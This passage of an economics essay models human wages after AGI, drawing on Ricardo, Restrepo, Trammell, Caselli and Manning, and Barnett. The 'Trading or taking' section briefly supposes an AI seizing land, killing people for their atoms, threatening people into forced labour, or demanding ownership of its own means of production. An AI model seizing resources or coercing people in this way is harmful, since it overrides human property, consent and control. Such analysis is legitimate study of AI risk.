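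Ricardo's numbers show how this affects pay. Suppose Portugal is so large that it makes its own cloth as well as wine. A batch of cloth takes 90 men there and a batch of wine takes 80, so a batch of cloth sells for 1.125 batches of wine, whatever England does. England needs 100 workers to make the cloth that 90 Portuguese workers could make, so an English worker earns nine tenths as much as a Portuguese worker. If AI takes Portugal's place, the cost of running the AI limits human pay, just as a rent of $50 limited the doctor to $10.

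But England also benefits from having such a large partner. Without trade, it gives up a batch of cloth to get about 0.83 batches of wine. At Portugal's prices it gets 1.125 batches, or 35% more. Portugal gains nothing, because it could already turn one good into the other at that rate.

People could gain from trading with an enormous AI economy while earning only a tiny share of its income. But they couldn't expect their wages to keep up with its growth.

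### Workers who cost more than they add

All these examples assume that hiring someone costs nothing beyond their wage. In practice an employer also has to explain the job, check the results, correct mistakes and wait for the person to finish. These are transaction costs, the costs of making a deal and carrying it out. If they exceed the value a worker adds, nobody will hire that worker even for free.

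In the doctor example, a human appointment saves a fifth of the compute that an AI appointment would need. If an AI uses more compute than that to brief the human doctor and check her work, the clinic does better without her. This limit doesn't depend on the rent of compute, which affects the cost of supervising her and the cost of replacing her equally. But if AI doctors became 100 times better than human ones, the limit would fall to 1% of the compute for an AI appointment.

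Mistakes can also cancel out what a worker adds. If an appointment handled by a person is worth $10 and a serious error costs $2,000 to correct, one error in 200 appointments cancels the gain. Delays are especially expensive where many steps depend on each other. If a factory earns $6,000 an hour, stopping it for one minute while a person approves something costs $100.

People sometimes argue that a very advanced AI would not trade with humans, just as humans do not trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, replies that ants would be quite useful to trade with. They could clean the insides of pipes, mend small cracks and chase other insects off crops. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. Grace guesses that a colony would work for $5 a day and could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria's floor. Light cleaning by a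 person costs around $35 an hour in the United States.

Grace thinks people don't hire ants because people can't tell them what to do, and because an ant may be unable to remember a deal and keep to it. AI can talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't apply. The two sides wouldn't need to share many ideas either. Grace notes that even being able to tell ants "go over there and we won't kill you" would be useful. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect the ants with Restrepo's model. They say an AGI would also have opportunity costs, so it might gain from leaving some work to weaker partners.

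The comparison with ants is less encouraging in another way, because ants can do many things that people can't, as Grace points out, while AI may eventually do everything that people can. People could then offer only a saving in compute, which would have to exceed the cost of dealing with them. Clear communication makes people cheaper to supervise, but they would still make mistakes and work slowly. They could avoid some of these costs by working outside AI-run companies. For example, a patient who goes directly to a human doctor doesn't need an AI to supervise the visit.

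### Trading or taking

Ricardo assumed that each country keeps its land and workers, and gives up only what it chooses to sell. A stronger party that did not respect property could take what it wanted if it gained more that way than by trading. A commenter on *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* objects that AI could kill people and turn their atoms into computer hardware.

Smith's argument doesn't cover this case because he assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits. He lists a separate worry that AI will successfully demand ownership of its own means of production.

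Grace argues that useful work is hard to take by force. People can kill a colony of ants and take its dirt, but they can't make the ants clean a floor. The argument is weaker for humans, because an AI that can explain a job to people can also threaten them, and people have forced each other to work for much of history. Land and energy are easier to take, since taking them doesn't require anyone's cooperation. If a family's field could hold computers that earn far more than the family does, a buyer would have to pay for the field while the family's property rights lasted, but could take it without paying if those rights ended.

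## What sets a wage when computers can copy any skill?

The human doctor could charge $200 an hour when compute was expensive and $10 when it was cheap, but that example assumed the rent of compute. Restrepo works out what compute would cost, and therefore what people could earn, in an economy that has AGI and keeps adding compute. In his model, average wages end up no lower than before AGI, but they stop growing with the economy, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

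Restrepo, an economist at Yale, discloses in the paper that he has been a member of the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, since May 2025. The council advises Anthropic on AI's effects on labour markets and growth, and Anton Korinek is also a member, as Hendrick (2025) reports in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*. Anyone can check Restrepo's algebra, so sceptical readers have more reason to examine his premises.

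### People and compute as two sources of work

Restrepo starts from a list of every kind of valuable work. For each kind, the quantity that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

L is the work people do, Q is the compute assigned to the same kind of work, and α is the compute needed to copy one unit of human work. If copying an hour of bookkeeping takes 3 units of compute, then 10 hours from people and 60 units of compute together supply 30 hours of bookkeeping. Within each kind of work, people and compute are perfect substitutes. If computers can't do the work at all, α is infinite.

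The model assumes that AGI makes every α finite, that each α eventually settles at a constant, and that compute grows without limit. Output depends on the quantities of all the kinds of work, with constant returns to scale. There is no other capital, and for physical jobs, Q stands for a bundle of compute and energy.

The first premise covers even work that seems to need a person. Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. He imagines a system that matches the best therapists in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is always available, and he doubts that many patients would still insist on a human. The premise still holds if such a system needs an enormous amount of compute, because therapy would then have a very large α.

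### Why machines end up in every bottleneck

In Restrepo's exact definition, a kind of work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the quantity of that work or the value of one more unit of it also grows without limit. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. In early slides, he called supplementary work "accessory" work.

The word "bottleneck" has caused some confusion. The economists Benzell and Fradkin report on their podcast that people at the conference where Restrepo presented the paper wanted him to rename the idea, because they used the word for work that AI couldn't yet do. Restrepo's definition doesn't depend on who can do the work.

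Benzell suggests that supplementary work is the same as work that is a gross substitute for everything else, but Restrepo's definition is stricter. It requires that the price of the work never exceed some fixed limit, however rich the economy becomes. Suppose two kinds of work are gross substitutes with an elasticity of substitution of 2. If one stays fixed while the other expands, the value of one more unit of the fixed kind rises with the square root of output, without limit. The fixed kind is therefore a bottleneck under Restrepo's definition, even though the economy could grow without any more of it.

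An example with two kinds of work shows why machines end up doing all bottleneck work. Suppose output is √(X1 × X2), where X1 is office work and X2 is care work. Copying a unit of office work takes 1 unit of compute, and copying a unit of care work takes 4. Each of 100 workers can do one unit of either. Before AGI, 50 people do each job, output is 50, and the wage is 0.5.

Now suppose this economy gains AGI and 3,600 units of compute. If machines did all the office work and people did all the care work, output would be √(3,600 × 100) = 600. One more unit of care would then add 3 to output. Supplying it would take 4 units of compute away from office work, which would reduce output by only about 0.33. Moving compute into care therefore raises output until there are 2,000 units of office work and 500 units of care, 100 of which people supply. Output is then 1,000.

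Restrepo's general proof has the same steps. Output must grow without limit, because the economy could always split its compute evenly among all kinds of work, and output would then rise in proportion to compute. If only people did some bottleneck work, the quantity of that work would stay bounded because the number of people is fixed, and the value of one more unit would rise forever. But the cost of copying a unit is α times the price of compute, and Restrepo proves that this price never rises as compute grows, once the α's have settled. The value therefore eventually exceeds the cost, and machines start doing the work.

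### From multiplying to adding

Once machines do some of every kind of work, a worker is worth the compute they save. In the example, a person saves 1 unit of compute by doing office work and 4 units by doing care work. All 100 people therefore work in care, which is equivalent to having 400 extra units of compute. The total, R, is then Q + 400.

The two kinds of work count equally in the formula for output, so the best plan spends half of R on each. That gives R/2 units of office work and R/8 units of care, since care costs four times as much. Output is √(R/2 × R/8), or R/4:

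Y = ¼ × (Q + 400)

In this example, compute and labour add to output separately. One more unit of compute adds 0.25 whether there are 400 units or 40,000, and one more worker adds 1, four times as much. If people alone did the care work, compute and labour would multiply each other, and every extra machine would make workers more valuable.

| Compute | Output | Price of a unit of compute | Wage | Total wages | Labour share |
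|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before AGI) | 50 | – | 0.5 | 50 | 100% |
| 400 | 200 | 0.25 | 1 | 100 | 50% |
| 3,600 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 39,600 | 10,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 100 | 1% |

The real wage stays at twice its pre-AGI level while output grows fiftyfold. Everyone has a job in every row because Restrepo assumes that all people work for whatever the market pays. By the last row, machines supply 4,900 of the 5,000 units of care, and people supply the rest.

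The same derivation works for any number of jobs and skills, as long as all work is a bottleneck. A skill's compute-equivalent units are the amount of compute needed to copy the most compute-intensive work that people with that skill can do. Output becomes A × (compute + the compute-equivalent units of all workers), where A is what one more unit of compute adds to output. The wage for a skill is A times its compute-equivalent units.

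If better AI halves the compute needed to copy each job, this wage doesn't change, because each worker saves half as much compute and each unit of compute produces twice as much. The wage depends on the ratio between the amounts of compute needed to copy the two jobs. If AI improved only at care, until copying a unit of care took 1 unit of compute instead of 4, the wage would fall back to 0.5. In this example, people gain from AGI only because some of what they can do takes more compute to copy than the rest.

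### Does the price of compute rise without limit?

Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that a richer society will keep bidding up the price of AI's best uses, so the opportunity cost of using AI will rise "without limit". If he were right, the upper limit on human pay would also rise without end.

In the example, the price of compute doesn't rise as society gets richer. The first 100 units of compute each add 0.5 to output. As the stock grows from 100 to 400, the output added by one more unit falls to 0.25, and it stays there afterward. Society demands more from AI as it gets richer, but it gets richer by having more compute, so supply grows along with demand. The total income of compute rises from 100 to 9,900 between the second row of the table and the last, and it can keep growing without limit. But human pay depends on the price of a single unit, which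 is limited.

Smith is still right that the price doesn't fall to zero, and it could rise if technology kept improving. When Restrepo adds AI research to the model, the level of technology multiplies everything in the formula for output, including what a worker adds. At the growth rates used earlier, 15% a year for compute and 5% for technology, wages in his formula would also grow by 5% a year. After 20 years they would be about 2.7 times as high, while output would be 38 times as high. Restrepo's statement that wages stay bounded therefore applies to an economy where only compute grows.

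The constant price also depends on constant returns. In *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals might limit growth even with AGI. Each extra unit of compute would then add less than the one before, and wages tied to compute would fall with its price. They also point out that Restrepo's production function includes people's tastes as well as technology. Constant returns then mean that people who become ten times richer want ten times as much of everything, but people spend a larger share of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment as they get richer.

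### Work that machines leave to people

Some supplementary work may never be worth automating, but Restrepo shows that wages for it also have a limit.

Suppose the example economy also has 20 portrait painters, who can't do anything else. A portrait adds 2 to output no matter how rich everyone becomes, and a machine would need 10 units of compute to paint one. Those 10 units produce 2.5 in other work, so no one uses them for portraits. The painters therefore paint all the portraits and earn 2 for each, which is twice what a care worker earns, but their pay per portrait is still 2 when the economy is fifty times larger.

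If buyers came to value portraits more as they grew richer, the price could rise from 2 to at most 2.5. Above that, using compute to paint would be profitable, and the extra portraits would hold the price down. Restrepo explains that some work stays with people because so many already do it that its price is too low to justify the compute. Jobs in such work are steady, but their pay doesn't rise.

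Journalists have made the result sound more certain than it is. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in the Fortune article *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough, but Restrepo only calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may be supplementary. If all work turns out to be a bottleneck, machines will do some of every kind. People can also keep jobs that machines also do, as the care workers in the example show.

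In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), wages level off if tasks are strong complements, because the gain from more productive machines exactly cancels the loss from crowding workers into fewer tasks. But if tasks are easy enough to substitute for each other, machines never take over some of them, and long-run wages can keep growing. So the limit on pay for work that machines don't do comes partly from Restrepo's assumption that a fixed amount of compute can copy anything.

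Thompson and colleagues doubt that assumption for sport. People watch athletes to see a human struggle and succeed, so it is hard to say how much compute would replace an athlete. They add that this may not matter much for growth, which could continue if machines did everything except supplementary work. Restrepo answers in his slides that art and sport compete with entertainment made by AI, and that things people value for cultural reasons are unlikely to be bottlenecks. Even if everyone considered some form of art infinitely valuable, he thinks it would support growing wages only for a select few.

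Benzell gives the example of a Jewish ceremony in which parents redeem a firstborn son by paying five silver pieces to a kohen, a member of the priestly family. He sees this as a small part of the economy that AI can't take, because a machine can't be a kohen. Fradkin can easily imagine a virtual kohen, but Benzell replies that a human rabbi would have to decide whether that counted.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) propose a much larger exception in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that once AI agents can do almost anything cheaply, the scarce input is people's capacity to check the agents' work. They think using AI to check AI gives false confidence because the systems share blind spots. In Restrepo's terms, checking would be bottleneck work with an infinite α, and checkers' pay could rise without limit. But Catalini and colleagues also describe how experts turn their own experience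 into training data for the systems that replace them, and to the extent that this works, α is finite again.

### The zone without AGI

The example also illustrates Restrepo's proof that a zone without AGI sets a minimum for average wages. If 10 of the 100 workers move to the zone, they produce a tenth of the old output, or 5. At a wage of 1 each, the rest of the economy loses the 10 they were adding. The move would raise total output only if the average wage were below the old 0.5. In competitive markets, no such gain goes unused, so the average wage can't stay below that level.

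Individual workers have no such protection. Suppose 50 of the 100 people can do only office work, and the other 50 can do only care work. All earn 0.5 before AGI. Once there are more than 150 units of compute, the care workers earn 1 each and the office workers earn 0.25, the value of the one unit of compute each of them saves. The average wage has risen to 0.625, but the office workers' pay has halved.

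The proof also requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. Benzell compares the argument to the old idea that anyone can walk into the forest, take some wood and make a knife. If a powerful AI takes the wood first, the people in the zone have nothing to start with. Restrepo points out that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise even then, and that people own those resources just as they own their labour. But people who own no land would not gain from higher rents.

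Benzell notes that in a model where compute is the only capital, AI can't draw investment away from equipment that makes people productive. In a real economy, investors who earn more from robots might stop building machines for people to use and spend less on training workers. Wages could then fall because people had worse tools and fewer skills.

Thompson and colleagues question Restrepo's choice to compare wages after AGI with wages in an economy where computers do no work, because today's economy is already partly automated. They think it is unclear whether workers would gain from the move from today's economy to one with AGI. They cite David Autor and Neil Thompson's finding that wages fall when automation takes over the tasks that require the most expertise.

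The example supports their doubt. Suppose there are 3,600 units of compute, but nobody has found a way to copy care work. Machines do the office work and people do the care work. Output is 600, and each worker earns 3. Then AI learns to copy care work, with 4 units of compute doing the work of one person. Output rises to 1,000, and the wage falls to 1.

The workers can't bring back the old wage by moving to a zone where machines do only office work. Each worker used to produce 6 units of output with 36 units of compute. But the price of compute has tripled, from about 0.083 to 0.25, because it now has a second use. Renting 36 units would cost 9, more than the 6 they would help produce. The proof guarantees only that wages won't fall below 0.5, which is what people could earn without any computers and far below the 3 these workers used to earn.

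Fradkin calls the zone argument "ridiculous". He also thinks the conclusion is almost built into the model, because if machines make only what people want, more machines are bound to be good for people. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to pay workers less than they add to output. That would break the link between wages and marginal products, on which all of Restrepo's results depend.

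### From the limit to the next hundred years

The labour share approaches zero as compute grows without end, but never reaches it. Restrepo's formula for the maximum labour share gives some idea of how long it might take to get close. The maximum is the compute-equivalent units of all people divided by the sum of those units and the world's compute, which in the example is 400 / (Q + 400), where Q is the world's compute.

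For real magnitudes, Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain can perform 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. Eight billion people could then perform about 10²⁵ to 10²⁸. Lichtenberg gives 10¹⁸ for all human brains combined, but that is the upper estimate for a single brain. The world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations per second in early 2023, so on these figures people still had thousands of times as much computing power as machines.

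Labour's maximum share would fall to 1% only once AGI had arrived and machines had 99 times as much compute as people. Between 2007 and 2023 the world's compute grew about a thousandfold, or 54% a year. At that rate, machines would have enough roughly 30 to 50 years after 2023. The growth rate affects this date far more than the estimate for the brain does. If copying a person took ten times as much compute, that would add only about five years, but if compute grew at 8% a year, it would take about 175 to 265 years for machines to have enough.

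Thompson and colleagues doubt that rapid growth will last. The performance that a dollar buys in ordinary processors improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. The graphics chips used for AI kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips, as they often have, but they also have theoretical limits. Without better chips or algorithms, more computing power requires proportionally more spending. Thompson and colleagues think the final state that Restrepo describes could be so far off that the path towards it matters more.

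Cost could also delay automation even after machines can do the work. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that people would remain cheaper for some of those tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year.

Benzell and Fradkin gave odds for the first hundred years after AGI. Benzell thinks there is a greater than 90% chance that the labour share will fall a long way, from about 60% today to perhaps 5%, 10% or 20%, and a less than 10% chance that it will fall below 1%. He sees a 70% chance that average real wages worldwide will be higher than today, and Fradkin says 80% in the recording. Discussing the paper changed Benzell's wage estimate by only one percentage point.

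Compute could pass the 1% mark within fifty years if it grew as fast as it has recently, so Benzell's low odds must mostly reflect doubts about the premises. He suggests that machines might take over 90% of jobs, then 95%, then 97%, and that the last few could still be essential a century later. In the example, if care work were such a job and nobody ever learned to copy it, people would keep earning half of all income however much compute there was, and with 39,600 units the wage would be about 10 instead of 1.

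## When does full automation raise wages, and when does it lower them?

*Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) describes how AGI would bring into conflict two expectations about prices that economists have long found reliable. The first is that when a population grows, wages may dip for a while, but the extra people find productive things to do and labour keeps its value. The second is about manufactured goods. If demand for socks quadruples overnight, socks become expensive for some weeks or months, until factories catch up. Then they cost about as much as before, or less, because manufacturers get better at making things the more of them they make.

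Byrnes describes AGI as a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do. It is therefore both a worker and a manufactured good, which leads to opposite predictions about its price. AGI labor should stay expensive because even a trillion AGIs could keep founding companies and finding new things to do, whereas most of a trillion hammers in one town would be worthless. But AGI should also become cheap, because factories can always make more chips and robots. Byrnes guesses that an hour of it would cost well under ten cents at today's prices. People can charge a good deal for the same work if AGI stays expensive, but if it gets that cheap, he expects human pay to be too low to buy food.

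The price of AGI at any moment depends on how fast supply grows relative to demand. When AGI is expensive, manufacturers profit by making more of it, and when it is cheap, anyone can profit by finding new uses for it. Since both supply and demand would keep growing, Byrnes concludes that the economy would grow by far more than 100% a year. That contradicts a third expectation, that economies never grow so fast, so at least one of the three must be wrong.

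The first two principles alone don't imply such extreme growth. In the equation for robots that build robots, if half of them build and a tenth wear out each year, growth exceeds 100% a year only when one robot can build more than 2.2 others in a year. Cheap AGI doesn't necessarily leave people hungry, either. As with the doctor whose pay fell to $10 an hour, that depends on what happens to other prices, and to work out those prices we need a model of what people and machines produce.

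### Returns to scale and substitutability

Philip Trammell provides one in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025). He writes output as

Y = F(AK, BL)

where A and B measure how productive technology makes capital and labour. Doubling B has the same effect as doubling the number of workers. Trammell assumes that K grows large, which leaves out a world that could build the robots but never does. He also holds B fixed, so that wages can't rise just because people themselves become more productive.

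The first assumption could fail if workers do most of the saving and their wages collapse, because the stock of machines might then shrink. The economist Alex Imas works through models of this kind in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* and concludes that the conditions for negative growth are probably too unrealistic to hold in practice.

With both assumptions in place, the effect on wages depends on returns to scale and on how well machines substitute for people:

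| | Gross but not perfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing returns | Wages may rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Constant returns | Wages rise | Wages settle at a level that may be high or low |
| Increasing returns | Wages rise | Wages rise |

With constant returns and gross substitutes, machines can produce everything without people, but each extra worker still adds a little more output when there are more machines. Trammell's example is Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))². If B and L are both 1, the wage is √(AK) + 1. Raising AK from 1 to 10,000 raises the wage from 2 to 101, while the labour share falls from 50% to 1%. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* also uses an elasticity of substitution of 2, in a model that includes non-AI capital. In that model, 10% more AI capital raises output by about 1.38% but wages by only about 0.35%.

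If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, constant returns give Y = AK + BL. The wage is then B, however many machines there are, so wages stop growing, but this doesn't show at what level. Trammell objects to estimating that level by taking an equation that fits today's economy, raising its substitutability parameter, and holding its other parameter fixed. He argues that the same equation can take several equally good forms, and that holding the other parameter fixed means something different in each, so the predicted wage could be almost anything. He reports that Anton Korinek, who co-wrote a calculation of this kind, agrees that nothing in particular justifies this method.

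With increasing returns to scale, adding robots raises wages even if robots are perfect substitutes for people. If output is Y = (AK + BL)², where K is robots and L is human workers, each new robot makes every other robot and worker more productive, as a larger population would. Wages also rise if robots and people are only gross substitutes, because the complementarity between them adds to the effect.

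Decreasing returns push wages down. Take Y = √(AK + BL), again with B and L equal to 1. The wage falls from 0.5 with no machines to 0.05 when AK reaches 99, because each person or robot has less to work with as more machines are added. If machines still complement people to some extent, that pushes wages up, and whether wages rise or fall depends on which effect is stronger.

### A robot that works for a kilowatt-hour

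Trammell argues that the conclusion that full automation lowers wages depends on decreasing returns, and that people without a background in economics often assume them without noticing. Many people find the conclusion obvious because they see no reason for anyone to pay a decent wage for work a robot can do for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity.

Suppose a translator earns $30 an hour, and a machine can do the same work with 15 cents' worth of electricity. If machines can do nothing else, the translator's pay collapses, because translations become cheap while rent, food and everything else cost as much as before. An industry runs into decreasing returns when it expands while others don't. Trammell suspects that the intuition comes from this familiar experience.

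But suppose a kilowatt-hour can replace an hour of any work, including farming, building houses and generating more electricity. If electricity stays scarce, buyers bid the price of a kilowatt-hour up towards $30, the value of the goods it can produce. If electricity becomes plentiful, the things people make with it get cheaper too. The translator may then earn 15 cents an hour, but 15 cents buys roughly what $30 used to buy. Owners of power stations may become very rich, which lowers the labour share but doesn't reduce what the translator can buy.

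This also removes part of Byrnes's puzzle. With constant returns, an hour of AGI work can stay worth the same amount of goods, as he expects of a worker, while the machine gets cheaper to make, as he expects of a product. Investors receive the difference as a high return, which they can spend on more machines.

### Robots need equipment too

Trammell shows that the equation Y = AK + BL doesn't limit people's earnings to what they could produce with their bare hands, because B can include the help they get from equipment. Robots don't replace equipment such as ovens, vans and computers, but use it alongside people.

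He starts from a standard production function in which output is

(equipment)^α × (workers)^(1−α)

and counts robots as workers. If the exponent α is one third, equipment earns a third of output and workers earn two thirds, so the equipment behind each worker earns half as much as the worker. A robot earns the same as a person, and investors put money into robots and equipment until a dollar earns the same in both. They therefore end up with equipment worth half a robot for every worker, human or not.

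More equipment makes a worker more productive, so the wage depends on how much capital it takes to build a robot. If that amount is D, the wage settles at about 0.53 × D^(1/3). The wage therefore doubles if a robot takes eight times as much capital to build.

Suppose each worker today has equipment worth $100,000:

| Cost of a robot | Equipment per worker in the end | Wage compared with today |
|---|---|---|
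| $25,000 | $12,500 | Half |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | The same |
| $1,600,000 | $800,000 | Double |

Trammell compares the arrival of robots to population growth. If the number of workers and the amount of equipment both double, wages don't change. Cheap robots are like immigrants who arrive with too few tools, so everyone has less equipment to work with. Technical progress that makes all machines cheaper by the same proportion doesn't change the final wage, but progress that makes only robots cheaper lowers it.

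The robots don't cause the wage gain in the last row. Today's $100,000 of equipment per worker earns half a worker's pay, so renting a $200,000 robot costs as much as hiring a person. Nobody would build a $1.6 million robot until workers had $800,000 of equipment each, and by then the wage would already have doubled. The robots would only stop it from rising further. Trammell's definition of full automation requires robots that undercut people at today's prices. In this example, such robots must cost less than $200,000, and wages then settle below today's level. Wages don't fall to zero, and they could still rise if people or their equipment became more productive for other reasons.

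### Capital that can do without people

In Trammell's experience, economists tend to make a different mistake, concluding from constant returns and a little complementarity that better machines can't lower wages. That would be true if all capital were alike, but some machines help people work while others work alone, and the second kind may improve faster.

In his example, firms can use capital in two ways:

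Y = A(1 − z)K + (zK)^α (BL)^(1−α)

Machines produce some output on their own, and people produce the rest with machines. A share z of capital works alongside people. A unit of capital working alone always earns A, so investors move capital between the two uses until a unit working alongside people also earns A.

Let α be one half, and set B and L to 1. A unit of capital used with workers earns 1/(2√(zK)), which must equal A, so zK = 1/(4A²). The wage is half the square root of zK, which comes to

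wage = 1/(4A)

| What a unit of capital earns alone (A) | Capital used with workers | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

Each tenfold rise in A cuts the wage to a tenth. The wage falls because capital moves from workers' tools to automated production, even though people are as skilled as before and nothing has become scarce. If money put into a fully automated factory earns ten times as much as before, nobody will buy a plumber a van unless the van also earns ten times as much, so the plumber keeps only the tools that make the most difference.

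Saving more doesn't raise the wage, because every extra unit of capital goes to the machines that work without labour. The total stock of capital, K, therefore doesn't appear in the formula for the wage. In this economy the wage goes to zero while output grows without limit, although returns to scale are constant and capital and labour are gross substitutes.

Restrepo's argument that a zone without AGI sets a minimum for average wages doesn't apply to these workers. People in his zone needed only their own skills, but these workers also need capital. Before machines could do much alone, a worker with one unit of capital produced 1, and the worker and the capital's owner each received 0.5. Once A is 5, the owner can earn 5 by using that unit elsewhere, five times what the worker and the machine could produce together. Even workers who owned their tools would earn more by renting them out and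 not working. A law that kept capital inside the zone would restore the wage of 0.5, but owners would lose nine tenths of what they could have earned elsewhere.

Wages don't fall if the technology that helps people work improves fast enough. When B can change, the wage in this example is B/(4A), so B has to grow as fast as A to keep the wage steady. Trammell writes that wages rise if both grow at the same rate, which is correct for any α below one half. With α at one third, B needs to grow only half as fast as A to keep wages steady, and a tenfold rise in A with no change in B would cut the wage to about 32% of its former level instead of 10%. The outcome therefore depends on how much more machines improve at working alone than at helping people, and on how much people's output depends on capital.

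### Theorems that promise higher wages

A falling wage under constant returns seems to contradict an old result that workers gain even from technology designed to use fewer of them. Herbert Simon gave a short proof in a 1965 book, as Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) recounts. Competition makes the price of a product equal to the cost of its labour and capital. Suppose a $1 product takes 0.02 hours of labour at $30 an hour, or 60 cents, and 40 cents' worth of capital. A new method needs half as much labour but 50% more capital. Capital now costs 60 cents, which leaves 40 cents for 0.01 hours of work, so competition for workers raises the wage to $40 an hour.

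Simon also found that wages can fall if the new method needs so much capital that capital becomes scarce and interest rates rise. If the cost of capital rises by a quarter, 75 cents of every dollar goes to capital, and the wage falls to $25.

The economists Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning proved a much more general version without knowing of Simon's. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, allow any number of goods and any number of kinds of worker, and technology can change production in any way that doesn't reduce what the economy can make. They assume constant returns, perfect competition and a constant interest rate, and reach three conclusions about real wages:

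- New technology raises pay for at least one kind of worker.
- It raises the average wage if machines and other investment goods don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods.
- It raises everyone's pay if people can move freely between occupations.

They reason that the extra output has to go to somebody. Owners of new machines receive only what those machines add, and owners of old machines can't gain if new ones cost no more than before, so workers must receive the rest. Manning explains in *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology* that the gains go to labour because it is the fixed factor. Labour's share of income may still fall, because the stock of machines may grow faster than wages.

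The condition for the average wage has held in the past, since most data show investment goods getting cheaper relative to consumer goods. Caselli and Manning construct an example in which the condition fails and the average wage falls. In it, technology makes machines much more useful for producing consumer goods but no easier to build, so the owners of machines collect the benefit. AI that found many new uses for chips without making chip factories cheaper would have a similar effect.

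The evidence on automation in today's economies mostly supports these theorems. Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is still above the level that would maximise wages, so further automation should raise pay.

Full automation is different because it can keep the interest rate high. In Trammell's example with two uses of capital, the return on capital rises from 0.5 to 5. Normally a high return encourages people to invest until the return falls again, which is why Caselli and Manning treat the interest rate as constant. They see no clear reason why technology would raise it. But they compare economies that have stopped growing, and note that in most standard models the interest rate depends on growth. If people discount the future by 2% a year and value every doubling of their consumption equally, consumption growth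 of 15% a year implies an interest rate of about 17%. Machines that can build more machines keep the economy growing, so investment never brings the return back down.

The result can also fail to hold in a less extreme economy. In a comment on Digitopoly's post, the economist Ben Moll mentions a project with Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo in which savers supply more capital only if it earns more. A technology that requires a lot of capital then raises the return on capital, as in Simon's exception.

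Market power can also lower wages. A constant mark-up of prices over costs doesn't affect the theorems, but Manning warns that technology could increase mark-ups. If a handful of companies controlled the only AI systems good enough to run a business, they could keep the gains that competition would otherwise pass on to workers.

Caselli and Manning exclude robots that are identical to people or better. With such robots, labour would no longer be a fixed factor. In their model, wages and all other prices would then fall to zero, a state they call total abundance. They add that studying how an economy got there would take a different kind of model. Their theorems are therefore good evidence against the claim that ordinary automation impoverishes workers as a group, but very weak evidence about full automation.

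### Workers who can't switch

So far the workers in Trammell's examples have all been alike. He also considers two groups that can't do each other's jobs:

Y = (√(AK) + √(B₁L₁))² + B₂L₂

The first group still complements machines a little, while machines are perfect substitutes for the second group. Suppose that everyone earned 2 before full automation, that 4% of people are in the first group, and that B₁ and B₂ are both 1.

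| | Pay of the 4 | Pay of the 96 | Average | Pay if all 100 could join the first group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AK = 400 | 11 | 1 | 1.4 | 3 |
| AK = 40,000 | 101 | 1 | 5 | 21 |

With 400 units of effective capital, the average wage has fallen, even though a small group earns more than five times as much as before. With 40,000 units, the average has more than doubled, but 96% of people still earn half of what they used to. If everyone could learn the small group's skills, everyone would be better off from the start.

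People change occupations on a large scale over long periods. Manning compares American occupations between 1980 and 2012 and finds that employment in them changed enormously but relative pay changed only modestly. By one of his estimates, when an occupation doubled in size relative to the others, its relative wage rose by only about 4%. He considers this suggestive rather than definitive evidence that workers move easily to where the demand is in the long run.

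Those changes took three decades, and they happened partly because young people stopped entering declining occupations. A fifty-year-old accountant can't adjust that way, and full automation could arrive in much less than a working lifetime. Changing occupations also helps only if other jobs still need people. Workers can train as nurses when factories close, but if machines can also do nursing, the remaining first group might consist of famous footballers, and workers can't join them by retraining.

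If people can't move, a government could tax the workers who gain and compensate those who lose. Caselli and Manning argue that taxes on wages would be enough for this, without a tax on robots. In the example, wage taxes are enough only at the later stage. With 40,000 units of capital, total wages for the 100 people are 500, enough to pay everyone 5. With 400 units, they total only 140, down from 200 before automation, so redistributing wages alone could not give everyone what they used to earn.

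## Could competition for land and energy push wages below the cost of living?

In Trammell's models, decreasing returns to scale pull wages down because people and machines have to share something whose supply doesn't grow with their numbers. Trammell considers this a weak force on wages in today's economy, but Barnett expects it to eventually outweigh the forces that raise them. In his January 2025 article arguing that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee any minimum level of pay, Barnett guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Even if wages fell that far, he thinks people could still live comfortably on investments, government payments and charity, and he is broadly optimistic about the future.

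### A return to Malthus

For thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, good farmland was scarce. When the population grew, each extra farmer had a smaller or poorer plot to work and added less food than the last. Better farming methods came too slowly to make up for this, so wages kept returning to a level that barely kept people alive. Economists call such an economy Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who described this in 1798. The pattern ended when innovation began to outpace population growth.

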